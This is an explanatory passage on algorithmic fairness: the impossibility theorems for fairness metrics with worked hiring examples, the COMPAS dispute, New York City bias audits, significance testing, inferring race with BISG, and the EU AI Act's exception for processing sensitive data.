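Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because it can rule out a perfectly accurate prediction. They also object that it is too weak. An employer could choose the 35 best applicants from group A and 35 people at random from group B, and the selection rates would still match. On average, only 7 of the 35 from group B would be qualified. This can happen without ill will if the tool has too little data on group B to tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

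Which metrics a tool can satisfy also depends on the number of places. With only 40 to fill, a perfect tool could recommend 20 qualified people from each group and satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity. But it would recommend all the qualified people in group B and only 40% of those in group A, so it would not satisfy equal opportunity.

### Why the error rates cannot all match

Chouldechova explained the pattern in the first column with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no tool applied to a group of N applicants with base rate p.

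1. The group has Np qualified people. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it recommends Np(1 − FNR).
2. A share PPV of all recommendations is right. For every right recommendation there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the tool recommends Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people.
3. The group has N(1 − p) unqualified people. Dividing the wrong recommendations by this number gives the false positive rate:

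FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. If base rates differ and the tool makes some mistakes, at least one of FPR, PPV and FNR must differ too.

The employer can only choose which measure will differ between the groups. Recommending 12 more unqualified people from group B would raise that group's false positive rate to 20% and satisfy equalised odds, as in the last column of the table, but then only half of the recommendations from group B would be right. Alternatively, the tool could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and still be right in 80% of its recommendations, but by the identity it would then recommend only 20% of the qualified people in group A.

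Chouldechova worked this out to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova confirmed both claims using records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the identity implies that this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The rest of the gap arises because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders.

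### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group, in the stricter sense;
- people who have the predicted quality get the same average score in both groups;
- people who lack it get the same average score in both groups.

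According to their theorem, all three can hold only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of qualified people in the group, so the average score is p. Write y for the average score of the qualified and x for that of the unqualified. Then px and py cannot vary freely, because the group average fixes them:

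(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If two groups share the same x and y but have different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every qualified person then scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

In the worked example, suppose the tool gives a score of 0.8 to everyone it recommends, 0.2 to the rest of group A and 0.05 to the rest of group B. These scores are calibrated. Qualified people have similar average scores in the two groups, 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B, but unqualified people average 0.32 in group A and 0.09 in group B.

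When groups have equal base rates, a tool can meet all three fairness conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everyone the same score would meet them but be useless, and a more informative score might not meet them. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so an employer cannot avoid the conflict by going back to recruiters.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result by showing that even two metrics can conflict when base rates differ between groups. Under that condition, scores that satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds carry no information about who is qualified, and no score satisfies both demographic parity and calibration. The paper notes that psychologists and statisticians had already found conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, while debating educational and employment tests. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that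 gaps between groups can persist even when nobody imposes conflicting metrics.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the data of two groups differ in any way, a tool can pass every metric on a finite list and still fail some metric that is not on it, even with equal base rates. This is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but the missing metric may be one that nobody has reason to care about. For example, the theorem applies even if two groups differ only in the average age of their CV files.

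### Approximate fairness

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few regulators demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV differ slightly between groups. They counted the combinations of these rates that satisfy the identity, in steps of one percentage point, across all pairs of base rates. Exact equality left 3,640 combinations, and a tolerance of 10 points left 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

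Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which scores can be nearly fair only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The two results are compatible, because the theorem does not specify how close to perfect prediction must be, or how close to equal base rates must be, for a tolerance of 5 points.

The base rates in the worked example differ by 30 points, but a better tool could still get within the tolerance. Suppose it recommends 43 people from group A, 40 of them qualified, and 18 from group B, 16 of them qualified. It finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups. Its recommendations are correct 93% of the time in group A and 89% in group B, and its false positive rates are 6% and 2.5%. The gaps in these three measures are all under 5 points. However, the impact ratio is still only 0.42, and the false positive rate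 in group A is still more than twice the rate in group B, because a tolerance in percentage points allows large relative differences when the rates are low.

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in five real datasets. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where men's and women's base rates differed by about 3 points, they found a fair selection no matter what share of people the program selected. For a Ukrainian-language exam, the base rates differed by only 6.4 points, but they found no selection that was fair between the sexes because both rates were very low. For diabetes risk in Bangladesh, where the base rates differed by 45 points, a fair selection existed only if the program picked 5 to 10% of patients. Their search used the true outcomes, so a model that has to predict those outcomes may not be able to find a fair selection even where one exists.

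*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) also includes demographic parity. Its method adjusts a finished model's outputs to keep violations of all three families of metrics small. In the paper's experiments, it reduced all three kinds of violation at once, with little loss of performance.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measured how much unfairness has to remain. They proved that a weighted sum of the gaps in reliability and error rates always equals what they call the total unfairness budget:

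budget = mean squared error × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)]

For a yes-or-no tool, the mean squared error measures the uncertainty that remains about an applicant after the tool decides. The bracket is group A's share of the qualified minus its share of the unqualified. In the worked example, the error is 0.118 and the bracket is 50/70 − 50/130 = 0.33, so the budget, which is their product, is 0.039. The gap in false positive rates accounts for 0.016 of it. The other 0.023 arises because the people the tool turned down are more often qualified in group A.

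An employer that changes the tool without making it more accurate can therefore only shift unfairness from one measure to another. Adding 12 unqualified people from group B equalises the error rates but makes the tool less accurate and raises the budget to 0.050. Similarly, when Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another and increase the total. Better prediction shrinks the total, so for yes-or-no outcomes accuracy and fairness mostly improve together. The total can mislead, though, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

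### Choosing a metric by the cost of each error

If some gap has to remain, a firm can try to choose the one that does the least harm. When a hospital uses a tool to decide who is offered extra care, the patients the tool misses bear most of the harm, so the false negative rate matters most. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) makes this argument for using equal opportunity wherever false negatives are the greater concern.

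In criminal justice, the two kinds of error harm different people. A false positive may keep a harmless defendant in jail, while a false negative may lead to a new victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. She also calculated how differences in error rates affect penalties. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, people who would not have reoffended serve on average 2.4 months longer in the group with the higher rate. If the label brings extra support instead of a longer sentence, the same difference favours that group.

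Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that demographic parity is of little use in medicine, because some illnesses are more common in one sex. They add that predictive parity reflects the interests of the decision-maker, while demographic parity and equalised odds reflect those of the people being judged. In the worked example, an employer who cares about reliable recommendations would be satisfied, but group B gets 20 recommendations to group A's 50. According to Napolitano, the draft European standard prEN 18283 would require providers to justify their choice of metric.

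Weighing the harms of different errors narrows the choice of metric, but it requires a judgement about whose errors matter more and how quickly the harm grows, which the metrics do not specify. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, observe that equal error rates may benefit one group and predictive parity another.

Penn and Patty also question the theorems' assumption that base rates stay fixed whatever the tool does. People may be more careful to pay their taxes or follow safety rules if the penalty is larger. In their model, the authority first equalises the error rates by randomly changing some decisions, then adjusts each group's penalties or rewards until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal, which removes the conflict. However, two people who get the same decision may face different consequences because of their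 group. Fines that rise with income already work this way, but a larger fine for one race would be disparate treatment. The approach also suits hiring poorly, because people cannot acquire a qualification as quickly as they can decide to obey a rule.

The law can also block simpler corrections. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by giving each group its own, partly randomised cut-off. Title VII bars US employers from doing this, so they would have to look for another model that comes closer to equal error rates.

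### Doubts about the base rates

All these calculations assume that the figures of 50 and 20 qualified applicants are correct. In practice, the figures come from records that may be biased. Suppose that 35 people in group B are actually qualified, but managers rate only 20 of them as qualified, and the tool recommends none of the other 15. Measured against the ratings, the tool recommends 16 of the 20 qualified people in group B, or 80%. In reality it recommends 16 of 35, or 46%, and equal opportunity fails badly.

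Grazioso and colleagues warn that equalised odds and predictive parity can both preserve such errors, because a tool that copied biased records perfectly would satisfy both. Demographic parity does not use the records, so it still works when they are missing or unreliable. This helps in hiring, where employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed. It may be one reason an audit law such as New York City's uses the impact ratio.

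The COMPAS figures raise the same doubt. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such tools predict future arrests. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so policing could explain part of the difference between 51% and 39%. The theorem still applies to the recorded rates, but it cannot show that the true rates differ.

Accurate records can also reflect an injustice. Group B might have fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools. The ratings would then be correct, but an impact ratio of 0.40 would still measure a real disadvantage. People who agree on every number can disagree about whether the employer is responsible for making up for it.

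### Many groups and overlapping groups

With more than two groups, an auditor has to decide which ones to compare. The impact ratio compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Grazioso and colleagues use the largest difference between any two groups, because they judge a system's fairness by how it treats the worst-off group. The number of comparisons grows quickly when attributes are combined. For example, two sexes, six racial groups and four age bands make 48 combined groups and 1,128 pairs.

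Testing race and sex separately can completely miss a gap between groups defined by both. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of Black men and white women but only 20% of Black women and white men, and all four groups are the same size. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so both tests give an impact ratio of 1. The ratio between the lowest and highest rates for the combined groups is 0.25. New York City's requirement to test combinations of sex and race would catch this case, but not a similar one involving age or disability.

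Testing combinations of traits, such as race and sex, also makes the metrics harder to satisfy together. The base rate for all women is an average of the rates for women of each race, so base rates differ at least as much among these smaller groups as among the broad ones. Bell and colleagues proved this and concluded that fewer fair models will usually exist. Many of the smaller groups also have too few people to give reliable rates.

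### More than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two results. A bank may offer several interest rates, and a hiring tool may sort applicants into tiers. Demographic parity then requires equal rates for every result k:

P(R = k | A) = P(R = k | B)

Equalised odds requires the same for every combination of the true category and the predicted one.

A common shortcut is to test one category against all the others. Suppose a tool puts 30% of group A in the top tier, 20% in the middle and 50% at the bottom, while the figures for group B are 10%, 40% and 50%. A test that compares the bottom tier with the other two combined shows no gap, though group A reaches the top tier three times as often as group B.

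Grazioso and colleagues measured how much this shortcut can hide. They sorted US census data into three classes by income and education, and found that the largest gap in prediction rates between men and women was 0.32. Testing only the low-income, low-education class against the rest gave a gap of 0.05. On records of university students, the shortcut understated the gap in predictive parity by up to 0.4. Part of the understatement comes from comparing one class's gap with the largest gap in any class. In the census data, testing only the class with the largest gap gave the full 0.32. The shortcut is therefore riskiest when an auditor tests only one split.

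Grazioso and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equalised odds can hold together when there are three or more outcome categories, even if the groups differ. Suppose applicants are unqualified, qualified or outstanding, and the groups differ only in how many are outstanding rather than qualified. A tool that cannot tell those two categories apart could pass both metrics. Grazioso and colleagues expect such cases to be exceedingly rare in practice. Equalised odds still conflicts with full equality of predictive value under broad conditions.

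Fairness criteria can also conflict when outcomes are on a continuous scale, such as a performance rating, but they don't always. Elzayn and Goldin constructed a case where the score is calibrated and people with the same rating get the same average score in both groups, even though the groups differ and the score is imprecise. These two criteria do conflict if one group becomes steadily more common as ratings rise and the scores do not exaggerate differences in the ratings. Many ordinary prediction tasks probably meet both conditions.

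### When each vendor chooses its own metric

Fairness metrics can also conflict in hiring systems assembled from several vendors' parts. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that if each vendor optimises its own metric, the complete system may satisfy none of them, and simple arithmetic supports this. In their example, the CV reader ignores protected traits, the ranking model aims for demographic parity, and the employer sets a cut-off that meets the four-fifths rule.

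Two vendors' tools can each meet their chosen fairness metrics exactly, yet meet none of them when used in sequence. Suppose the first vendor's product is the original tool, which forwards 50 people from group A and 20 from group B and satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. A second vendor's tool ranks the forwarded applicants and recommends the top half of each group, so its own impact ratio is 1. Suppose its model works well for group A, where 24 of its 25 choices are qualified, but no better than chance for group B, where 8 of 10 are. Measured from the original applications, the combined impact ratio is 0.40. The combined process recommends 48% of the qualified people in group A and 40% in group B. Of the people it recommends, 96% are qualified in group A and 80% in group B.

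Even if every vendor uses the same metric, a hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule when each stage passes it. Selection rates multiply from one stage to the next, so three stages with an impact ratio of 0.85 each produce a final ratio of 0.61. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that the rules leave it unclear whether to measure at screening, at interview or at the final hire. They want vendors to disclose their metrics when signing a contract, and auditors to test the assembled system.

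### Identical numbers, different causes

Group metrics may fail to distinguish a fair process from an unfair one, even when all of them are used together. Hardt and colleagues proved this for every test that uses only the group, the true outcome and the prediction, which includes demographic parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration.

Suppose two employers use different hiring tools that both produce the counts in the worked example. One tool relies on a typing test for a typing job, and the other on the applicant's postcode. Every group metric is the same for both tools, yet most people would judge them very differently. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out which features each tool uses and why those features predict success, which requires an experiment or access to the model. The investigator also has to decide which reasons for a difference are acceptable.

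## Statistics computed from the records of systems in use

Most required bias tests start with an employer's own records because these show how a system affected real applicants. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide which records to count and how large a gap between groups matters. Often nobody recorded the applicants' race.

### A New York City bias audit, step by step

*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York works through an invented audit under Local Law 144, in which a vendor gives an auditor the records of a CV-screening tool from several employers. The auditor then:

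1. sets aside everyone whose sex or race is unknown, 250 people in this case, and reports how many there were;
2. calculates each category's selection rate, such as 667 ÷ 1,390 = 48% for men;
3. calculates each category's impact ratio, such as 47% ÷ 48% = 0.98 for women;
4. does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined.

If the tool sorts people into several classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each class. These are some of the city's figures:

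| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The last row has the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, for a group of 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out their impact ratio. The summary must still state how many there were, their selection rate and the reason for the exclusion, so a reader could work out the ratio.

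In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) want the city to drop the 2% rule because it hides some of the groups the law is meant to protect. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells audit software. Dropping the rule would make more figures public, but many of them would be as fragile as the one for these 17 women.

When a tool scores applicants but doesn't select any, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. Under the same Rules of the City of New York, a category's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and the impact ratio compares scoring rates. In the city's second example, a tool rates 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the women, a ratio of 0.82. In the categories that combine sex with race or ethnicity,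 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33.

A very small group can set the rate against which the other categories are compared. In that example, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the top rate because three of them score above the median. They make up 2.4% of the sample, too large a share to leave out. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and the ratios of the other categories would have fallen by about a quarter.

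The scoring rate also does not account for the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the ratio of the groups' scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them come from the first group, the second group's selection rate is one-ninth of the first group's.

The calculation ends with these ratios, since the law sets no pass mark.

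### When two tests disagree

An impact ratio measures the size of a gap, but not how easily chance could have produced it. For that, a significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.70, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of 0.34. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. A much larger employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,700 of 10,000 women. Its ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold, but the p-value is about 0.00002, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large.

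| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 10 of 20, 7 of 20 | 5,000 of 10,000, 4,700 of 10,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Gap in selection rates | 15 points | 3 points |
| Range consistent with the data (95%) | 15 points in women's favour to 45 in men's | 1.6 to 4.4 points in men's favour |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.00002 |

Both tests are correct, but reporting the gap with its range, as in the fourth row, gives more information than either test alone. The small employer's gap may be large or may not exist, and its records are too few to show which. At the same rates, the gap would become statistically significant with about 85 applicants of each sex. The large employer's gap is almost certainly real, and whether three points matter is a question of law and judgement.

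The two tests also disagree in the city's own CV-screening example, where each flags a group that the other doesn't. The ratio for Black men is 0.81, just above four-fifths, but their gap with white men is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is below four-fifths, but their gap isn't significant (p = 0.37).

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the starting assumption of a significance test to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the proof. Small employers will nearly always pass if the auditor presumes that a tool is fair and fail if the auditor presumes that it is biased, since a sample of, say, 40 records can seldom prove either. A stricter threshold for significance misses more biased tools but wrongly flags fewer fair ones. At the 5% level, an auditor who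 tests 100 positions with no real gaps should expect about five false alarms. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not set a standard of significance and leaves the choice to each auditor.

### Measures for scores and for percentage-point gaps

The standardised mean difference compares the average scores of two groups without using a cut-off:

SMD = (average score of group A − average score of group B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

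The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If group A averages 0.62, group B averages 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.20, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.06 divided by 0.20, or 0.30. Psychologists conventionally call an SMD of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels have no legal standing.

The marginal effect, as US lenders often use the term, is the difference between two selection or approval rates in percentage points. It was 15 points for the small employer and 3 points for the large one.

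The same tool can look very different on these measures. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the SMD is 0.30. The other measures then depend on how many people the firm accepts.

| Cut-off | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Impact ratio | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 98.4% | 96.8% | 0.98 | 1.6 points |
| Middle | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0.79 | 12 points |
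| Very high | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.49 | 1.6 points |

A firm that hires only the highest scorers could correctly report both a very small marginal effect and a very low impact ratio. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is useful to a vendor that doesn't know which cut-offs its clients will choose. But it compares only averages, so it can miss a gap that exists only among the top scorers.

In regression analysis, "marginal effect" instead means how much the chance of approval still differs by group among people who are alike in income, debts and other recorded factors. The result depends heavily on which factors the analyst includes.

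### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A disparate-impact case in the US can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. For software, looking for one means building and comparing other versions of the model. This is feasible because many models can predict equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that equally accurate models can select different people and differ in their disparate impact.

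A search usually starts by measuring the existing model's accuracy and impact ratio on data it was not trained on. The developer then produces alternatives, for instance by:

- removing one input at a time, to find those that add much to the gap and little to the accuracy;
- retraining with other settings or another random starting point;
- giving more weight to training examples from groups the model serves badly;
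- choosing a different target, such as performance after a year instead of a manager's first rating;
- adding a penalty for the gap to the quantity that training minimises.

The last method replaces the usual goal, the lowest prediction error, with the lowest value of

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Running the training with many values of λ yields a range of models to choose from.

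Suppose the original hiring model is right 80% of the time and has an impact ratio of 0.72. A second model, without commuting distance, is right 79.8% of the time and has a ratio of 0.81. A third, trained with a strong penalty, is right 78% of the time and has a ratio of 0.90. The second model is an obvious improvement. The developer cannot tell from the search whether the third serves the employer's purpose "about as well", because that is a legal question. The penalty also requires the developer to use race or sex during training, even if the finished model never receives it, and lawyers disagree about whether that is disparate treatment.

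*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that firms should therefore have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find it. Placing the duty on firms makes sense because a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the model. The claim about "nearly all cases" needs some care, because a developer who tries 500 models will find some that look fairer by luck. The developer therefore has to test the chosen model again on fresh data.

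Such searches have the longest history in US lending, where *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) found that firms' methods vary widely.

### Choices about the data that move the result

Pooling records from several employers can hide a gap that exists at every one of them. Suppose one employer selects 80% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B, and a second selects 20% and 15%. The impact ratio is 0.75 at both. If 200 people from group A and 300 from group B apply to the first employer, and 300 from group A and 200 from group B apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 44% and 42%, a ratio of 0.95. The pooled ratio is higher because more of group B's applications went to the first employer, which selects a larger share of both groups.

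Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. If one employer selects 80% of applicants from each group and the other selects 20%, but most of group B applies to the stricter employer, the pooled ratio can drop to 0.79. Calculating the ratio for each employer and job before combining the results avoids both problems.

People whose group is unknown can affect the result just as much. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 known members of group A and 45 of 100 known members of group B, so the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their group. If all of them belong to group B, the true ratio is 0.65 if the tool selected 20 of them and 1.05 if it selected 60. The city's rules require leaving these people out, which is harmless only if they resemble the people who answered. They may not, since applicants who expect discrimination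 may be the least willing to state their race.

When a tool changes, the result depends on the period chosen. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men all year, but an update in July cuts the rate for women from 47.5% to 35%. With equal numbers of applicants in each half, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.95 for the first half, 0.70 for the second and 0.83 for the year. An employer could publish any of the three. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets no period and says only that an audit using limited data should explain why.

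Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend using only data from the last 12 months that is relevant to hiring in New York. The population breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the data came from elsewhere. They also note that auditors depend on the data their clients supply, and propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, warn in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that audit quality will vary without an agreed procedure. They favour having the client run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, as in financial auditing. They think auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of their own work, but concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping.

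### Inferring race from a name and an address

New York's auditors may not infer race, but US lenders routinely do, because the law generally bars them from asking about it except for mortgages. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which US regulators have used in discrimination cases against car lenders, among others. It combines two pieces of census information using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

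P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

As *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains, the first term comes from the Census Bureau's surname lists, which show how people with each surname describe their race. The second is the number of people of a given race in the neighbourhood divided by the number of people of that race in the whole population.

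In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 35% are Black and 5% are Hispanic. Their country has 200 million white, 40 million Black and 60 million Hispanic people. One person with the surname lives in a neighbourhood with 1,000 white, 3,000 Black and 600 Hispanic residents. Another lives in a neighbourhood with 4,000 white, 200 Black and 300 Hispanic residents.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
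|---|---|---|---|
| P(race given surname) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| First area: residents per million of that race | 5 | 75 | 10 |
| Product | 3.00 | 26.25 | 0.50 |
| Probability in the first area | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Second area: residents per million of that race | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Product | 12.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability in the second area | 86% | 12% | 2% |

The analyst can label each person with the most likely race or use the probabilities as weights. With weights, the first applicant counts as 0.88 of a Black applicant and 0.10 of a white one. Labeling misclassifies every Black person with this surname in the second area as white.

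The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives with the same surname often live near each other. Greengard and Gelman (2023) address this weakness in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* by adding voter records that show which surnames occur where. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census data are also flawed, because the census often undercounts minority groups and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

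### How wrong the guesses are

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) took a version of BISG that also uses first names and tested it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It labelled about 81% of them correctly, but it labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (32%) as white. In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) found that ordinary BISG labelled 28% of non-white voters in three southern states as white. Their own method cut this to 17.8%, though they work for the company that developed it.

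Errors like these shrink the measured gap if they are unrelated to the decision being tested. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. At the North Carolina rates, about 23% of the people labelled Black would be white, and 11% of those labelled white would be Black. The measured gap would be about 13 points instead of 20.

In practice, the errors follow a pattern. BISG tends to label Black people in prosperous, mostly white areas as white, and they may also be the most likely to get a loan. The measured gap can then be too large or too small.

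Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, understated a racial gap in loan approvals. They studied about 12,000 small-business owners who applied for loans through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. The gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points when race was estimated with BISG and 2.3 points when it was judged from LinkedIn photographs. Photographs are also a proxy, and not everyone has one online, but in a separate set of loans they matched borrowers' stated race better than BISG did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.52). Greenwald and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because a lender that knows regulators use BISG can improve its figures by approving more people whom BISG labels Black, whether or not they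 are.

Xin and colleagues found that using inferred race overstated the gap in car insurance premiums between Black and white drivers. They matched the North Carolina voters to average premiums. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters by stated race, and $3.42 higher by inferred race. For Asian voters, inferred race slightly understated the gap. The premiums in this study vary only by postcode, age and sex, and the inferred race labels also depend on address. Because geography has so much influence on the test, the overstatement is probably larger than an insurer would see with its own customers.

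*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) presents a statistical correction that reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, area and other recorded characteristics. This assumption is reasonable for party registration but doubtful in hiring, where a recruiter may reject one Black applicant and not another because of how their names sound.

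BISG is therefore a reasonable way to choose which lenders to examine more closely, but a BISG estimate that shows no gap is weak evidence that a lender has none. The method is unsuitable for decisions about individuals.

First names indicate sex fairly well, but nothing in a name or address reveals a disability. Many disabled applicants don't disclose their disability, partly for fear of rejection, and a tool may treat people with different disabilities very differently. A video interview that scores speech, for example, could penalise someone with a stammer but not a wheelchair user. Because there are so few records for each condition, an employer will usually learn more by testing the tool with disabled volunteers than from its selection rates.

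### Europe's exception for sensitive data

In the EU, data protection law is an obstacle to bias testing. It generally prohibits firms from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health (normally including disability), unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not among them, so a firm can test for gaps between men and women more easily than for gaps between ethnic groups.

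Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added in 2026, creates an exception for finding and correcting bias. Providers of high-risk systems may use it to meet their duties under Article 10. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may use it to look for bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

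The processing must be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed "necessary", and the Council and Parliament raised the standard, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. The firm must also meet all of these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent the firm from reusing the data, and it applies up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes;
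- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the firm documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the firm records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Two of these conditions, read strictly, would make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to stop an employer from passing its applicants' ethnic data to the vendor, which knows how the model scores them. It might even prevent an independent auditor from seeing the data. The duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected means that a firm may have to collect them again to check that the correction lasted.

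*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) describes the earlier, narrower version of the exception as part of a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The privacy objection is that a file of applicants' ethnicity and health can leak, or be used for the discrimination it was meant to detect. Allowing almost any firm that uses AI to keep such a file increases that risk. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), warned that simplifying the AI Act must not weaken fundamental rights. According to a summary on Mondaq, they wanted the exception limited to cases where the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious.

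The legislators reply in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official name of the Omnibus. They state that bias detection is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination, and that bias can arise from deployers' actions and in systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that assess applications for permits. The final text partly accepts the objection. It adopts strict necessity and names the kinds of harm that count, but does not require the harm to be serious.

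The reply is convincing on the main point, since a firm cannot find an ethnic gap if it is not allowed to know anyone's ethnicity. But the firm does not necessarily need everyone's data. A few hundred applicants from each group are enough to reveal a large gap, so strict necessity may often mean collecting data from only a sample. The sample would have to be representative, which is hard to achieve if answering is voluntary.

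### Monitoring over time

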